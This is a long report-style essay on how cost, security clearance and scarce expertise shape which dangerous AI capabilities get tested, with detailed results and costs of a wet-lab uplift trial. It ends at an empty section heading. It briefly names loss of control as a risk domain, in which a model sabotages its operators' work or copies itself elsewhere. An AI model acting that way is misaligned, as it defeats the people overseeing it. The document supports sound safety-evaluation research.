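# How cost, security clearance and scarce expertise affect which AI risks get tested

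## How AI models are tested for dangerous abilities and what each test requires

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, or could cause it by acting on its own. Most of the models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually run the tests before launching a model and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. The European Union's AI Act now requires these tests for the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California make developers report theirs publicly, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

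AI models are tested more thoroughly for some dangerous abilities than for others. Researchers have spent a summer in a laboratory testing whether chatbots help novices grow cells and produce a virus, while one developer's published nuclear tests consisted of about three hundred multiple-choice questions and some conversations with experts. This difference may reflect the size of the risks, but it may also reflect the money, permissions, partners and qualified people available to testers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what each kind of test needs.

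### Risk domains and testers

A risk domain is a kind of harm for which testers examine a model. Seven come up again and again:

- Biological: the model helps someone obtain, make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
- Chemical: the model helps someone make or use a poisonous agent such as nerve gas.
- Nuclear: the model helps someone build a nuclear explosive or get the material for one.
- Radiological: the model helps someone spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.
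- Cyber: the model helps someone break into computer systems, or breaks in by itself.
- Manipulation: the model changes what people believe or do, in ways that harm them or others.
- Loss of control: the model acts against the wishes of the people running it, for example by sabotaging their work or copying itself elsewhere.

Developers and governments often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, although they test for them very differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has one section for each of four kinds of catastrophe: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research that speeds up whole technical fields. It has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) offers a reason for putting chemistry and biology first that is based on risk, not convenience.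 (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.) OpenAI considered these the catastrophic risks with the lowest barriers to entry.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. The main developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, reports that the company ran most evaluations in-house. Developers also bring in outside organizations, including METR, a non-profit that studies how far models can work on their own, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that writes virology tests. Irregular, a security company, has assessed the hacking abilities of OpenAI models, and the consultancy Deloitte has graded trials for Anthropic.

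The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British technology ministry that tests leading AI models before and after launch. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear stockpile and has tested AI models for nuclear risk.

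Anyone can test a model that is already on sale. To test one earlier, an outside body needs pre-release access, which only the developer can grant. It often also needs a version without safeguards, because the finished product refuses dangerous requests, which hides what the model can do. Anthropic has such a version, called "helpful-only", and only Anthropic can provide it.

### Four kinds of test

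The table runs from the least demanding kind of test to the most demanding.

| Kind of test | People | Place and equipment | Access and approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated evaluation | Specialists to write the questions; engineers to run them | Computing | The model, preferably a version that does not refuse |
| Expert red-teaming | A panel of specialists in the domain | Secure computer access | A version that does not refuse; vetting of the experts |
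| Uplift trial without a laboratory | Participants in at least two groups; expert graders | Computers that keep AI away from the control group | A model that stays the same throughout; usually ethics approval |
| Wet-lab trial | Participants for weeks; laboratory staff and assessors | An equipped biosafety laboratory | All of the above, with biosafety training |

An automated evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a tester can run on any model without human participants. One example is the capture-the-flag puzzle, common in student hacking competitions. The organisers build a practice website with a deliberate flaw and hide a line of text, the flag, behind it. Solving the puzzle means finding the text, and a program can check the answer. OpenAI tested its o3-mini model on more than a hundred of these puzzles, allowing 12 attempts at each and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.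 The model solved 61% of the high-school puzzles and 21% of the professional ones. These scores depend on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing used to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI described its results as probable lower bounds because better elicitation could raise them substantially.

Running such a test takes little besides computing, but writing it takes specialists. SecureBio supplied 350 virology questions for the o3-mini tests. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer another set of questions, on faulty laboratory protocols, so that it could compare the model with people. One nuclear security fellow at MIT wrote both of OpenAI's nuclear question sets. A good score can also overstate a model's ability. In one automated test, a model designs DNA fragments that might get past the checks of DNA-synthesis companies. Anthropic intends to retire this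 test because the scoring may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand for dangerous help and rate its answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic engaged more than a dozen biology experts and two experts in defence against chemical weapons. They scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. This kind of test needs few people, but they must have the relevant expertise, and with so few the result can depend on one person's opinion. When three chemistry experts later judged Claude Mythos 5.1, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero.

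Anthropic has run a similar exercise with a harmless task. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists, but graders could not reliably tell which ones. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which may be true, but Anthropic reported no team that tried it that way. Paskov and colleagues see the same weakness in red-teaming generally, which often lacks the controlled structure needed to support claims about cause and effect.

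Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with an AI model than without it. Uplift trials measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. The stand-in can be an ordinary task. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied AI help with legal work, and recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

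Some tests need participants but no laboratory. In one trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using the new model averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the 10 using an older Claude model averaged 6.6. A third group, with only the internet, had six people. With groups this small, a few different recruits could change the averages a good deal. Novices can also take part. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, while 47 with a technical background did computing tasks, typically one each.

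Much can go wrong in such a trial. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins whose motives and skills differ from an attacker's. Members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot. The developer may also change the model during the trial. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study and noticed that a supposedly unchanged model was refusing more and more requests. Researchers also have to recruit participants again to test the next model.

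These burdens affect which tests developers run. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a safety non-profit's comparison of AI companies, lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic ran its automated tests of Mythos Preview on several snapshots of the model, but ran red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot because they take longer. It now reserves the right to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, saying the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping them is sensible if Anthropic judges the model correctly, but it then has to base that judgement on the cheaper tests.

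A wet-lab trial is an uplift trial in which participants do physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In the first task, participants used a pipette to dilute yellow food dye into a series of 15 samples, and a machine measured their accuracy. So many missed the accuracy standard for moving on that the researchers relaxed it on the second day. Later tasks included growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow green.

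The study required a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the standard for moderately hazardous organisms, along with an ethics board's approval, safety training and hourly pay for the participants. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and the control group's laptops blocked AI tools. The other group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. New models from these companies became available partway through. Two couriers carried the samples so that the assessors would not know which group had made them. An advisory board that included national security experts had to authorise publication.

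Even 153 participants were too few. The researchers had expected about 19% of the control group to finish the core tasks, but fewer than 7% did. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Clearance and Restricted Data

A security clearance is a government's permission for a vetted person to see classified information. Whether a test needs people with clearances depends more on its subject than on the kind of test, so a developer may be unable to run even an automated quiz if the questions are classified.

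Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. US law has a category for information about them called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, it covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has removed from the category. Most secrets begin when an official decides to classify something, but information about weapon design belongs to the category because of its subject, whoever produces it.

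This complicates both writing questions and grading answers. Anyone who writes a question about a real step in weapon design must know the step, and the question may reveal part of it. If a model then proposes a particular design choice, a grader without clearance cannot tell whether it would work, and a cleared grader who marks it correct confirms a secret to everyone who sees the mark. The US government has the same problem with its own training material. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* is a booklet for recognising nuclear secrets that nobody has marked as secret, and the department warns that it is "necessarily limited" because it is unclassified.

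### Coverage

For comparing domains, coverage has four parts: whether anyone tests the domain, how deeply they test it, who does the testing, and whether the results are published. A domain can do well on one part and badly on another. Even when tests are done, for example, the results may not be published. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

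In the nuclear domain, testing has been strong on some parts and weak on others. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists began red-teaming an Anthropic model in a top secret environment in April 2024, which Anthropic believed to be a first for a frontier model. This coverage is strong on the first three parts, since people who know the secrets spent a year probing the model. The findings, however, remained undisclosed, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024). Anthropic did publish a result in *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, but it is for a filter the company built afterwards with the NNSA. The filter caught 94.8% of test queries about nuclear weapons, which does not show how much Claude itself knows about them.

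OpenAI published the results of its nuclear testing of o3-mini. Ten experts held 123 conversations with the model and rated 61 of them low risk, 54 medium and 8 high. Other reviewers later downgraded all eight high ratings. OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that it therefore could not properly assess certain steps in weapons development.

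## Three views of what decides which risks get tested

For o3-mini, OpenAI listed ten evaluations on chemical and biological weapons and three on nuclear and radiological weapons. The remedy depends on whether risk, money or a lack of clearances explains this difference. If risk explains it, no remedy may be needed. A larger budget would help if money is the cause, but would change very little if the cause is a lack of clearances.

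Each view has supporters, but few of them set out to explain in general why some risks get tested and others don't. Most were defending a decision about one model, asking for a budget, or describing an obstacle they had faced. Some give reasons that fit two of the views.

### Coverage follows risk

On this view, developers test hardest where AI could do the most harm, so uneven coverage shows that they have set priorities. OpenAI reasoned this way in the o3-mini system card of January 2025, when it said it put chemistry and biology first because those fields have the lowest barriers to entry.

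The barriers are the things a person needs in order to do harm, such as materials, equipment and skill. Building a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no chatbot can supply either. Good advice from a model makes an attack much more likely if the attacker mainly lacks knowledge, but it changes little if the attacker also lacks uranium. Biology's barriers are low only by comparison. OpenAI judged in the same document that its models could not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work takes hands-on laboratory skill.

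Three months later the company turned this kind of reasoning into a rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five conditions:

- Plausible: OpenAI can trace a path from the model to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
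- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

Three groups of capabilities met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list because it decided that persuasion did not meet them. Within the first group, OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because a biological attack could be worse. That argument is about severity, whereas the argument about barriers is about likelihood. A full ranking would need both, since expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it does.

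Supporters of this view also argue that a test is useful only if its result could change what the developer does. Suppose that stronger safeguards would prevent 100 units of harm, and that a wet-lab trial has a 1% chance of persuading the developer to add them. On average, the trial would prevent 1 unit of harm. If the money it costs could prevent 2 units elsewhere, the trial is a waste, even in a serious domain.

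OpenAI organises its testing along these lines. Every model covered by its framework goes through automated evaluations, and if the scores stay below preset levels, its Safety Advisory Group can end testing there. Expert red-teaming and wet-lab trials count as "deep dives", which the group can recommend when it needs more evidence.

Anthropic reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. It judged that Opus 5 did not advance beyond the earlier Claude Mythos 5, so it ran only automated evaluations for chemical and biological risks, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. The automated scores alone did not justify this, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better, scoring 0.59 against 0.56 on virology questions that include images. Anthropic relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model, including Opus 5's tendency to waste effort checking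 its own work. It also acknowledged that automated tests may miss risks from general improvements in a model's usefulness for research.

A developer may also test a domain lightly because it trusts a different safeguard. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, OpenAI argues that monitoring after launch deals with many manipulation risks, such as covert influence campaigns, better than testing before launch.

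Developers may rank risks and test the highest first, but they rarely publish the ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the written safety policies of 12 developers. Nine monitored two to four domains, and most did not explain why they had included some risks and left out others. None published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it left out nuclear and radiological risks because it considered research on their likelihood immature, but a risk can be large even if it has not been well studied. The paper assessed only what companies had written down, so some may have ranked the risks privately. OpenAI, for example, reports estimating both severity and probability for CBRN, cyber and loss of control.

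The "measurable" condition fits less well with a pure ranking by risk, because a danger can be plausible, severe and new and still miss OpenAI's list if nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked categories as established areas where the company has "mature evaluations". The argument from resources starts from the fact that evaluations mature where somebody has paid specialists to write them.

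### Coverage follows resources

On this view, testers cover the domains for which they have budgets, staff and willing partners. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes the case for CAISI. After Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks by themselves, IFP described the federal government as largely unprepared. It puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million to do all the readiness work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

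IFP also priced a limited version of the centre at $26 million. That version would still test new American and foreign models for the main dangers, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The larger budget would pay for a more comprehensive set of tests, run more often. By IFP's estimates, more money would therefore affect the depth of testing more than the range of risks covered. IFP also expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons risks with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy. Even with more money, CAISI would struggle to test for these risks if those agencies had no staff to spare.

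*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside testers as a small number of private organisations, often specialised in particular risks, with a fraction of the computing power, staff and tools that developers have. When developers do share non-public information with these testers, most of the work concerns biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks. This list resembles both a ranking by risk and a list of the existing testers' specialties.

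Developers have plenty of money, so what they test depends on what they choose to spend it on. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied tests for problems such as bias, privacy and environmental impact in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They read 186 reports that developers had published with their models and interviewed ten people from developer organisations. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another, from a non-profit developer, mentioned a lack of research staff.

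The reports fit this account. Developers reported most consistently on offensive or otherwise sensitive content, which interviewees linked to the risk of embarrassment. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could report them. But Reuel and colleagues excluded biosecurity and similar domains, where the incentives may differ. A company whose model helped a terrorist would face far worse than embarrassment, so it has a commercial reason to test for weapons risks even if no customer asks.

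In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) take a broader view of resources, asking who controls the computing, data, funding and model access that an evaluation needs. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. No published record shows that Kenya ran the models.

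Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests without controlling these resources never achieved more than partial independence. Such a team can propose a neglected risk, but it can't test for it without someone else's agreement. The division between those who designed tasks and those who ran models also appeared in the joint exercises, whose members were mostly high-income, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Most of this evidence concerns who controls a test and bears only indirectly on whether testers neglect nuclear or chemical weapons.

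### Coverage follows people, time and permission

Others accept that tests cost money but think some other shortage usually limits testing first. A member of the team that ran Active Site's wet-lab trial, writing for METR, considers the shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle to more such trials than cost. The author also says that such trials conflict with launch schedules, because developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The author would therefore run large trials about twice a year, separately from launches, and use them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

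Short deadlines can affect which domains get tested as well as how thoroughly. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, though they can still find obvious problems with basic prompting and red-teaming. A short deadline therefore favours domains that already have working tests, because a tester who starts from nothing will not finish before launch. The comparison between shorter and longer periods assumes the same number of staff, so some of the benefit of a longer period comes from the extra hours of expert work.

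Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days, while aviation certification takes months. Testers lose part of that time to technical trouble. Some faults in a developer's system appear only after hours of testing, and query limits slow the work. They think a lack of time and resources together may be the greatest barrier to rigorous assessment, so their position fits partly with this view and partly with the previous one.

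Developers as well as governments grant permission to test, and a developer can grant it for some risks and not others. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic gave outside parties a near-final version of the model for autonomy and several other risks, but disclosed no such outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. They still objected that this conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and warned that slow tests of this sort may become impractical as models improve. The gap in outside testing for chemical and biological weapons is hard to explain by a low estimate of the risk, because developers treat this domain as one of the most serious.

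Governments control access to secrets. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks closely to a list for further research. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the need for plutonium or enriched uranium. Those barriers suggest the risk is smaller, while secrecy would keep OpenAI from measuring it whatever its size. OpenAI did not separate the two reasons, so its decision supports both the view that the size of a risk decides whether it gets tested and the view that access to secrets does.

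### How a sensible plan can leave out a serious risk

An invented example shows why a mismatch between testing and risk need not be a mistake. A tester has a budget of 4 units. Each domain has a cost to test and a value, meaning the harm that the test is likely to help prevent.

| Domain | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Cyber | 1 | 6 | 6.0 |
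| Chemical | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |

The best plan covers biology, cyber and chemistry. It costs 4 units and has a value of 20. Nuclear testing is the second most valuable item, but it would use up most of the budget. Nuclear and cyber together also cost 4 units but have a value of only 14, and nuclear and biology cost 5, which is over budget. The best plan therefore leaves out nuclear testing even though it includes the least valuable domain.

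A larger budget improves the plan only at certain amounts. A fifth unit adds no value, because no combination costing 5 is worth more than 20. With 6 units, the tester should drop chemistry and add nuclear, for a value of 24. With 7, the tester can cover all four domains, for a value of 28.

Now suppose that no tester has the clearance for the nuclear test. The plan for 4 units stays the same, so someone who saw only that plan could not tell whether cost or secrecy had excluded the nuclear test. The difference appears with a larger budget, because without clearance the value stays at 20 with 5, 6, 7 or 100 units.

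The example assumes that a domain gets a full test or none, but a tester can also run a shallow one, such as a quiz built from public information. A lack of money or clearance therefore often leads to weak coverage rather than none. The example also assumes that the tester knows the values in advance, and the views differ on those too.

### Where the views part

The table sets out five disputed points and what each view would lead an observer to expect.

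| Disputed point | If risk decides | If resources decide | If people, time and permission decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a larger budget would change | Little, unless a result could alter a launch or a safeguard | Testers add domains or test the same ones in more depth | Little at first: posts stay empty and secrets stay closed |
| Why developers skip costly trials | Cheaper tests have settled the question; trials return when they no longer do | Nobody pays; trials appear where a funder does | Too few teams and too little time; trials happen between launches |
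| Why nuclear testing is thin | Attackers face high physical barriers | The tests are expensive and win few customers | Few testers may see the secrets; cleared agencies test in depth and others barely |
| How rich and poor testers compare | They choose much the same domains | Richer testers cover more | Equally rich testers differ if only one has clearances or early access |
| What happens when a risk estimate rises | Testing soon increases | Testing stays where contracts and question sets already exist | Testing increases late, once people have been trained or vetted |

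The risk view is hard to refute if its supporters can decide afterwards what a test was worth, because they can explain any gap by calling the missing test useless. It can be properly checked only when a developer states beforehand which results would change its decision. Comparing the risks that get tested with independent risk rankings also helps, although the example shows that even a perfectly rational tester can depart from such a ranking.

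A shortage of money is also hard to tell apart from a shortage of specialists, because money pays salaries. One way to distinguish them is to see whether new specialists enter the field within a year or so when a tester offers higher pay. If they do, the shortage was mostly one of money. If the same few virologists and weapons physicists only move between employers, total coverage hardly changes, and the shortage is one of people, which training can close only over years.

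The deciding factor may also differ between domains. Secrecy could limit nuclear testing, while launch schedules limit wet-lab trials and budgets limit what a small country's institute can do. Evidence of how testing changes when one factor changes is therefore more informative than a record of who tests what at one point in time.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). This should give outsiders earlier access to models, but it does not train more specialists or give them security clearances. If outside testing soon spreads to neglected domains, lack of access was a large part of the problem. If the evaluators keep to the domains they already know, the neglect is more likely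 to come from a shortage of specialists or money, or from a judgement that the other risks matter less.

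## What wet-lab trials cost and what they add to cheaper tests

Wet-lab trials are the most demanding way to test a model, so if money limits testing, the effect should be easiest to see here. Active Site's trial, which ran from June to August 2025, offers the best evidence because a co-author has disclosed what it cost.

### What the Active Site trial found

Hong and colleagues based their five tasks on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Pipetting was a warm-up, and measuring the RNA in a sample was an extra. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

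The main measure was the share of people who finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Results for the single tasks, which Active Site lists in its own summary, lean slightly towards the models.

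| Task | What counted as success | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | Dye dilutions within 5% of the target | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | Human cells alive after three transfers to fresh containers | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | Two rings of DNA that match the target sequences | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus | A set concentration of harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
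| Measuring RNA | An estimate within a factor of two | 10% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the last four tasks. The difference came closest to significance for growing cells, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% against 63%). Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

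Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. Those steps are not independent, because each task's steps follow one another and an early advantage can carry over to every later step. The models probably helped a little, but they probably didn't make success more than about two and a half times as likely.

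Most people who forecast the result expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although 17 people are too few to settle which group forecasts better.

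Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and again estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it.

Good scores on cheaper tests can move such estimates much further in the other direction. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts, whose median estimate of the yearly risk of a similar epidemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The comparison between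 the two surveys is loose because they used different people and the second asked about several abilities at once. Still, anyone following only the question sets would have had reason to raise their estimate that year, and the laboratory result gave them a reason to lower it again.

Whether a wet-lab trial's result is worth the price depends on how people use it. The forecasters thought the outbreak risk would be 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them, so they would take a bad result seriously. But revising a forecast is only a step towards changing safeguards.

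### Why the models helped so little

Computer-based tests had suggested much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a right answer. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58. So even in computer-based tests, models that helped with short questions did not always help with longer work.

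A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Much of what Active Site's participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models lowered their rating of how much the models helped, while those without models raised their estimate of how much models would have helped.

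*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a second explanation. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, focusing on one part of the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

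In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right pieces, but many of them had requested other pieces too. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 did. Those 12 are 21% of the original 56, which suggests that most people failed because they lacked manual skill, but they are 41% of the 29, which suggests that bad advice was a much bigger cause. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other participants might have failed even with the right pieces and method, so 41% is the most favourable reading.

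Choosing pieces of DNA is done on a computer, so an automated test could have caught the models' mistakes at a fraction of the cost. But the people running the trial only learned that this step was worth testing when they watched novices go wrong. A large trial can justify part of its cost by showing which cheap tests to write.

The reassuring result may also not last. In their reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore find more uplift even if novices are as clumsy as before.

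Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think people rely too much on laboratory work as an obstacle to misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The control group's results partly support this. More than half of these novices kept human cells alive with only the internet to help them, though far fewer completed the harder tasks.

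An attacker might also hand the bench work to somebody else. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two novice trials, describes a case that neither covers: a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or a cloud laboratory carries it out. (A cloud laboratory runs experiments to order, largely with robots.) A trial of novices doing their own bench work provides little evidence about that case, however many people take part.

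Automated tests have meanwhile become more like real lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Such a test can show whether a model reads a result correctly, but not whether a novice would have produced the result or asked the right question about it.

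### What the trial cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to the co-author who wrote about it for METR. That is about $12,400 per participant. It also took the full attention of four people for more than a year. The sessions lasted only eight weeks, so most of that time went on designing and piloting the tasks, getting approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, recruiting participants, and analysing the results.

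Of the four frontier models that launched during the trial, participants got OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, so the results provide very little evidence about either.

The average of $12,400 overstates what one more participant would cost, because most of the costs are fixed. Somebody has to design the tasks, equip the laboratory and write the analysis whether ten people take part or a thousand. Each extra person adds only marginal costs, such as pay and materials. If participants earned $20 an hour, for example, someone who attended the average of 37 sessions would have received about $3,000, a quarter of the average cost, with materials on top.

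This matters because the trial was too small. Based on pilot work, the researchers assumed that 58.5% of people without models would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. At those success rates, by a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That would cost about $10 million at the original trial's average cost per participant, and perhaps half as much or less if most of the extra expense were pay and materials. It would also need a bigger laboratory, since Active Site already had to split its participants into morning and afternoon shifts.

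Writing good questions is expensive too. METR's post estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader set on biology research, cost $2.9 million. The trial cost nearly five times as much as the Virology Capabilities Test and about two-thirds as much as LAB-Bench.

Question sets are cheap to rerun on a new model, but they soon become less useful. Much of their value came from showing that a model was worse than experts, which let a developer largely rule out serious help from the model. Once models beat the experts, a developer can no longer rule that out from the score, and most sets reach that point within months. It therefore makes sense to compare tests by price per year of useful life. The table does this for the three prices, using two assumed lifetimes.

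| Test | Price | Per year, if useful for six months | Per year, if useful for two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | $3.8 million | $0.95 million |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | $5.8 million | $1.45 million |

METR's author uses this reasoning to argue that trials are less extravagant than they look, but it also applies to the trials themselves. A finding that mid-2025 models gave little help stops being reassuring once much better models arrive, and work by SecureBio and RAND suggests that they arrived about a year later. The control group's results stay useful for longer. They show what novices can do with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about, and can still serve as a rough baseline for later trials.

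Even a worn-out question set can show that a weaker model remains below the experts, or reveal a sudden jump between two versions of a model. So the Virology Capabilities Test is still much the cheapest of the three, but a wet-lab trial is not in a different class of expense from a serious question set.

### What a trial with ten people can show

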